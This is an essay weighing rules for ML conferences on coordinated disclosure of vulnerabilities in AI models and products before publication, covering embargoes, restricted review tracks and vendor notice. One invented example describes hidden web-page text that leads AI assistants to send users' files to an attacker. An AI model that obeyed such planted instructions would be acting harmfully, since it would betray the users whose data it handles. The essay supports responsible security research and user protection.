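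At present it is hard to tell from a paper whether its authors reported a vulnerability to the vendor. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. None of them clearly stated that the authors had used coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. This is partly because many of the attacks were on models the researchers had trained themselves or on old models such as BERT. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also didn't say whether anyone had told the vendor. Some authors may have done so without mentioning it, and a compulsory statement would make this clear.

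A statement alone doesn't protect anyone if it truthfully says that the authors told nobody, so the next option is to require notice by the rebuttal deadline, as S&P does. Authors would send the report, enter its date in the submission system and attach a copy that only the chairs can open. The area chair would check for this entry before recommending acceptance. Authors who can't meet the deadline would write to the chairs beforehand.

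This works only if submissions stay confidential until then. If ICLR follows last year's timetable, it will make papers public about 40 days before the discussion ends, so it would have to require notice by the submission date or earlier.

The conference should ask only for proof that authors sent a report. If it also required a reply, a vendor could block a paper by not answering. Conferences that can accept papers conditionally can check again for a report before acceptance becomes final. USENIX already makes acceptance depend on authors posting their code and data, where these can be public. An ML conference could similarly make acceptance final only after authors enter the date of their report.

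### Rules about what the public can see

A restricted track would let authors submit before the disclosure window ends. Authors request it on the submission form and give the date the window closes. The chairs approve or refuse the request before the conference posts any submissions. They assign three or four reviewers who don't work for the affected vendor or its competitors, and hide the paper, its title and its reviews from everyone else. When the window ends, the conference publishes the paper and its reviews. The track limits the number of readers, but it can't protect papers from a flaw in the submission system like the one ICLR dealt with in 2025.

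*Peer Review in ML/AI Conferences Should Separate Publication from Presentation* (2026) proposes parallel tracks with different levels of openness, including an anonymous track and one in which the conference releases all review data. A restricted track would apply the same principle to limit openness rather than increase it.

A less secretive option is to publish an abstract and withhold the details. Authors prepare a complete paper for reviewers and a short public abstract that describes the kind of system affected, the possible harm, what users can do and when the full paper will appear. The area chair checks that the abstract doesn't give away the method. On the announced date, the conference replaces the abstract with the paper.

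It is hard to judge how much the notice reveals. PAI gives the example of an organisation that publishes only the parts of its work it considers safe, and a student who then reconstructs the rest and makes it public. If anyone can query a model, a skilled person may be able to find an attack just from knowing that it exists and roughly what it does.

Authors could also publish the paper but withhold the code or the successful prompts. Lent and colleagues count a lack of usable code as a failing in 36% of their sample, because without it defenders have to rebuild an attack before they can test their own systems. Lohn and Hoffman also wanted researchers to publish more working examples. These are good reasons to release the code once the window ends, unless it would still be dangerous.

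A conference could also embargo an accepted paper until a fixed date. The authors tell the publication chair how long the vendor still needs, and the conference holds the paper until a date no later than its opening day. It then publishes the paper automatically, even if the vendor objects. USENIX already has this arrangement.

Authors as well as vendors can misuse an embargo. On the oss-security mailing list, someone asked what maintainers should do if a researcher wants to keep a flaw secret until a paper or talk comes out. Rich (2018) replied that, unless there was a good reason to wait, such as coordinating with other affected parties, they should fix the bug anyway and report the researcher to the conference. He wanted conferences to turn away speakers who ask maintainers to leave users unprotected "for the sake of their own ego trip". An embargo should therefore bind only the conference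 and the authors, so the vendor can release a fix as soon as it is ready.

### Exceptions and other venues

Any fixed rule will suit some papers badly, so a conference could appoint a small committee to grant exceptions. The chairs choose perhaps five people with experience of security and ML before the submission deadline. Authors explain their case, and the committee answers within a few days. It can lengthen or shorten the window, excuse authors who have nobody to notify, or let authors publish when a vendor doesn't respond. Members recuse themselves when a case involves their employer or its competitors. After the papers appear, the committee publishes a summary of its decisions so later authors know what to expect.

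At S&P, the program chairs grant extensions themselves. Cattell and colleagues proposed a panel with a harder job, deciding whether a reported flaw in a model is valid. A conference committee would only decide when a paper can appear, and reviewers would still judge whether the attack works.

The last option is to send these papers to security venues. The chairs announce in the call for papers that they won't consider work on unfixed vulnerabilities in deployed products, and they reject such papers without review. This is the least work for an ML conference, but it has several problems:

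- USENIX accepts ML papers only if they are relevant to the broader systems security community, and may otherwise reject them without review. An attack that interests ML researchers may not qualify.
- Authors who miss ICLR's deadline of 25 September 2026 for this reason would have to wait 123 days for the next USENIX deadline, and until August 2027 for publication.
- If S&P rejects the paper, the authors can't submit it there again until a year after their original submission.
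- Security venues have limited room. IEEE has cut S&P talks to about five to seven minutes because it accepts more papers every year. If 1% of the valid submissions to ICLR 2026 had gone to security venues instead, they would have had to review about 195 more papers.

### Two invented papers under each option

In the first invented paper, a flaw in one company's interface lets customers read fragments of other customers' conversations. The company has a working channel for reports and needs 60 days to fix the flaw. In the second, text hidden in a web page makes assistants built on many models send their users' files to an attacker. Companies that host their models can add a filter in 30 days, although one company never answers the report. Some of the vulnerable models are open-weight, and nobody knows who runs copies of them.

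This example assumes the conference uses dates like ICLR's. Authors submit on day 0, submissions normally become public on day 14, the rebuttal ends on day 54, decisions follow on day 82, and final papers appear on day 110. Authors tell vendors on day 0, except under the rebuttal rule. Under that rule, they wait until the last permitted day, and the conference keeps submissions confidential until day 110.

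| Option | Leak in one company's interface | Weakness shared by many models |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Public on day 14, 46 days before the fix | Public on day 14, 16 days before the filters |
| Notice by the rebuttal deadline | Public on day 110, 4 days before the fix | Public on day 110, 26 days after the filters |
| Restricted track | Public on day 110, 50 days after the fix | Public on day 110, 80 days after the filters |
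| Public abstract, details withheld | Notice on day 14, details on day 110 | Notice on day 14 can warn people who run copies; details on day 110 |
| Publication embargo | Closes the 4-day gap left by the rebuttal rule | Gives hosted services time they don't need and delays the warning to others |
| Exceptions committee | Can add the missing 4 days | Can allow publication once the filters are ready, despite the silent company |
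| Security venue | Fits the topic; public on day 320 through USENIX | Chairs may reject it as outside the venue's scope |

For the interface leak, a restricted track works best. The company finishes its fix before anyone else learns of the flaw, and the authors face no delay. The notice adds a small risk and doesn't help much, because customers can't repair the interface themselves. They could stop sending it sensitive text, but only if the notice names the company, which would also help attackers find the flaw.

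The second paper is a much harder case. After day 30, more secrecy doesn't help the companies that responded, but it keeps the method from attackers who might use it on open-weight copies. The people running those copies can protect themselves only if they hear about the danger, and a notice on day 14 could advise them to stop their assistants from sending files. If the paper described a jailbreak instead, the notice would help little, because the person running the copy might be the attacker.

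Either way, the second paper would require a lot of reporting. Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers have asked them several times where to report flaws that affected multiple developers. A conference that requires notice should therefore tell authors how to reach a coordinator.

### The case for adoption

The most direct argument is that users are safer. In the first test case, the restricted track removes 46 days in which anyone could read about the leak and use it. Attackers can move quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, in which attackers had exploited more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only flaws that attackers went on to use widely, so it doesn't measure how often they exploit a newly published flaw.

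A restricted track would also benefit authors, who could finish their experiments, then report the flaw to the vendor and submit the paper on the same day. At ICLR, authors who want to give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw have to report it weeks before they submit, or skip the conference.

A common rule would also treat authors more equally. Today, a group that notifies nobody can publish before a more careful group that waits. A written rule would give students something to cite when a supervisor is in a hurry, and reviewers something to cite when they think authors should have contacted the vendor.

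Notifying the vendor before submission would also mean that reviewers who work there don't have to choose between protecting users and keeping the paper confidential. Lent and colleagues discuss this dilemma, which Kohno and co-authors posed as a thought experiment, and suggest that authors could avoid it by planning disclosure from the start. The S&P rule only partly solves the problem, because authors can wait until the rebuttal to notify the vendor, and reviewers may read the paper weeks earlier.

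There is less evidence that a rule would change what authors do. According to Lent and colleagues, authors at the venues that published the 80 papers already have to follow the ACM's general code of ethics. That general duty evidently didn't lead them to report disclosure in their papers. A specific question on a form would probably do better, but no one seems to have compared an ML conference before and after it added such a question.

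### The case against, and which replies hold up

Yang (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, argues that AI conferences should make peer review more transparent. A restricted track would make it less transparent for some papers. In the test calendar, the public would lose 96 days in which to examine each one. Supporters can reply that the conference will publish the paper and its reviews later. This would let everyone see how the reviewers behaved, but it would be too late for outsiders to correct mistakes before the decision.

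Later correction isn't a reliable substitute. ML conferences have no official process for correcting published errors, according to the proposal for a refutations track, which lists an award-winning ICML 2023 paper among those that other researchers have publicly contested. A conference could reduce the risk by asking an outside expert to test each hidden attack, or by letting the vendor comment in writing and the authors reply.

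A rule may also give vendors too much power, because a company could keep asking for more time. A fixed end date that only the conference can change would address this. To adopt one, NeurIPS would have to rewrite its rule that authors should follow the system owner's procedures. PAI also warned that a company could keep its own research secret for commercial reasons and call this responsible publication. Authors who work for the vendor should therefore get the same maximum window as everyone else. No conference rule can help authors who have signed a vendor's confidentiality agreement.

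Another objection is the extra work for volunteers. Suppose 195 papers request the restricted track at a conference the size of ICLR, and each takes half an hour to check. A five-person committee would need about 98 hours in total, or 20 hours per member, in the two weeks before submissions become public. This is possible but unpleasant, and the committee would still have to answer questions that come up during the rebuttal.

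Even if few papers qualify for the track, others may apply. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in ML peer review for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. Over 80% supported releasing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% supported releasing rejected manuscripts. Respondents were also concerned about bias against resubmitted papers. At a venue that publishes every submission, a track that hides rejected papers would therefore appeal to authors with no vulnerability to protect. The conference can remove most of that appeal by publishing the track's rejected papers as soon as their disclosure windows end.

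Preprints make any such rule easy to evade. S&P, USENIX and SaTML all let authors post papers online during review, so authors could notify the vendor, enter the date on the form and post the attack the same day. A conference could reasonably forbid preprints for papers in the restricted track, because those authors have asked for secrecy. For other papers, it could require authors to notify the vendor some minimum time before any public version appears, and check compliance by comparing the two dates.

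This reply doesn't work for authors who are willing to submit somewhere else. They can post the attack at once, and an ML conference can't stop them. The rule still has some value because it mostly benefits authors who want to wait but can't under the current timetable.

The objection that some flaws have no fix is correct for part of the second test case. A delay doesn't help when nobody can use the time to protect users, as with a jailbreak that works only on open-weight models. The rule should exempt such papers or let the exceptions committee release them early.

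### Which papers the rule covers

An ML conference needs a narrower rule than S&P's, which covers every vulnerability in a deployed system. So many models are in use somewhere that S&P's rule, taken literally, would cover a large share of ML attack papers. Lent and colleagues, for example, consider BERT and a similar model from Meta, RoBERTa, candidates for coordinated disclosure because Google and Meta still distribute official versions. A private report about an old model also may not lead anyone to act.

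A workable rule could require authors to report an attack privately if they have shown, or have good reason to think, that it works on a system outside the laboratory, and if someone who receives the report could use it to protect people. Authors would first assess whether both conditions are met, and reviewers could challenge their answers. The rule would usually not cover an attack on a model the authors trained themselves, unless they know that a product works the same way.

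For papers that a disclosure rule doesn't cover, a conference could fall back on the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which says that authors whose work might open security vulnerabilities should recommend or implement ways to protect against them. This is useful to people who run open-weight copies of a model, because they can use a defence described in the paper but won't see a private message to the model's developer.

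### When a vendor doesn't answer

The conference should start the window on the day authors send the first report through the vendor's published channel. If the vendor hasn't answered after two weeks, the authors write again and contact a coordinator. They may publish when the window ends, whether or not anyone has replied. They keep copies of their messages in case the chairs ask for them. If several companies are affected, the authors notify all of them on the same day, and the publication date stays the same even if one company doesn't reply.

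Sometimes the vendor no longer exists. Lent and colleagues describe another thought experiment from Kohno and co-authors, about a flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients, whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publication would let patients make informed decisions but might frighten them about something they can't change. A disclosure window doesn't help here, because no manufacturer is working on a fix. Authors can take the case to an emergency response team or a trusted group of specialists, and the exceptions committee should give them time to do so before the paper appears.

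### Credit for a hidden paper

Researchers who keep a result secret may lose the credit for it. PAI mentions a researcher who holds back a discovery for fear of misuse and cannot register it without publishing. This is a serious problem for a disclosure rule, because authors who expect to lose credit will look for ways around it.

The simplest solution is for the conference to print the original submission date on the paper. Authors who don't want to rely on the conference can also publish a cryptographic commitment. They combine the paper *m* with a long random number *r* and put both through a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short string:

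*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

On the day of submission, the authors post *c*, from which readers can learn nothing useful about the paper. Later they release *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches *c*, the authors must have had exactly that text when they posted *c*, because finding a different text that gives the same result is practically impossible. The random number stops people from testing guesses about the contents. The commitment doesn't show that the results are correct, or that the authors were the first to find them.

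If another group posts the same attack after the hidden paper's submission date, reviewers should also treat the two papers as independent and not mark down the hidden one for lack of novelty. Nor should they penalize the other group for failing to cite a paper it couldn't have known about. Even with these rules, people tend to cite the version they saw first, and a submission date on the paper published later won't fully make up for that. A public abstract would help more because readers could see early who has claimed the result.

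If two groups independently submit the same vulnerability to the restricted track within weeks of each other, that suggests an attacker could find it too. The chairs would know about both submissions, but neither group would know about the other's. The chairs could shorten both disclosure windows without revealing who the other authors are, and ask both groups to tell the vendor about the earlier date. The conference's rules would have to mention this possibility, because reviewers and chairs otherwise promise not to use what they read.

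### What happens to authors who break the rule

The usual sanction is rejection, which S&P and NeurIPS both allow. This may deter authors, but it doesn't protect users of the affected product, because rejected authors can still post the paper and the vendor may still not know about the vulnerability.

If the authors forgot or misunderstood the rule, the chairs should insist they send the report. They can then hold the paper until the vendor has had its minimum time, and reject it only if the authors refuse. This takes longer than an immediate rejection, but it gets the report to the vendor.

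False statements deserve a harsher response, such as rejection of the paper, or a ban from later conferences if the truth comes out after publication. Retracting a published attack doesn't make it secret again, so the penalty can only discourage others. The chairs should also avoid punishing honest authors more than dishonest ones. If admitting that the vendor doesn't know leads straight to rejection, some authors will tick "not applicable" and hope no reviewer objects.
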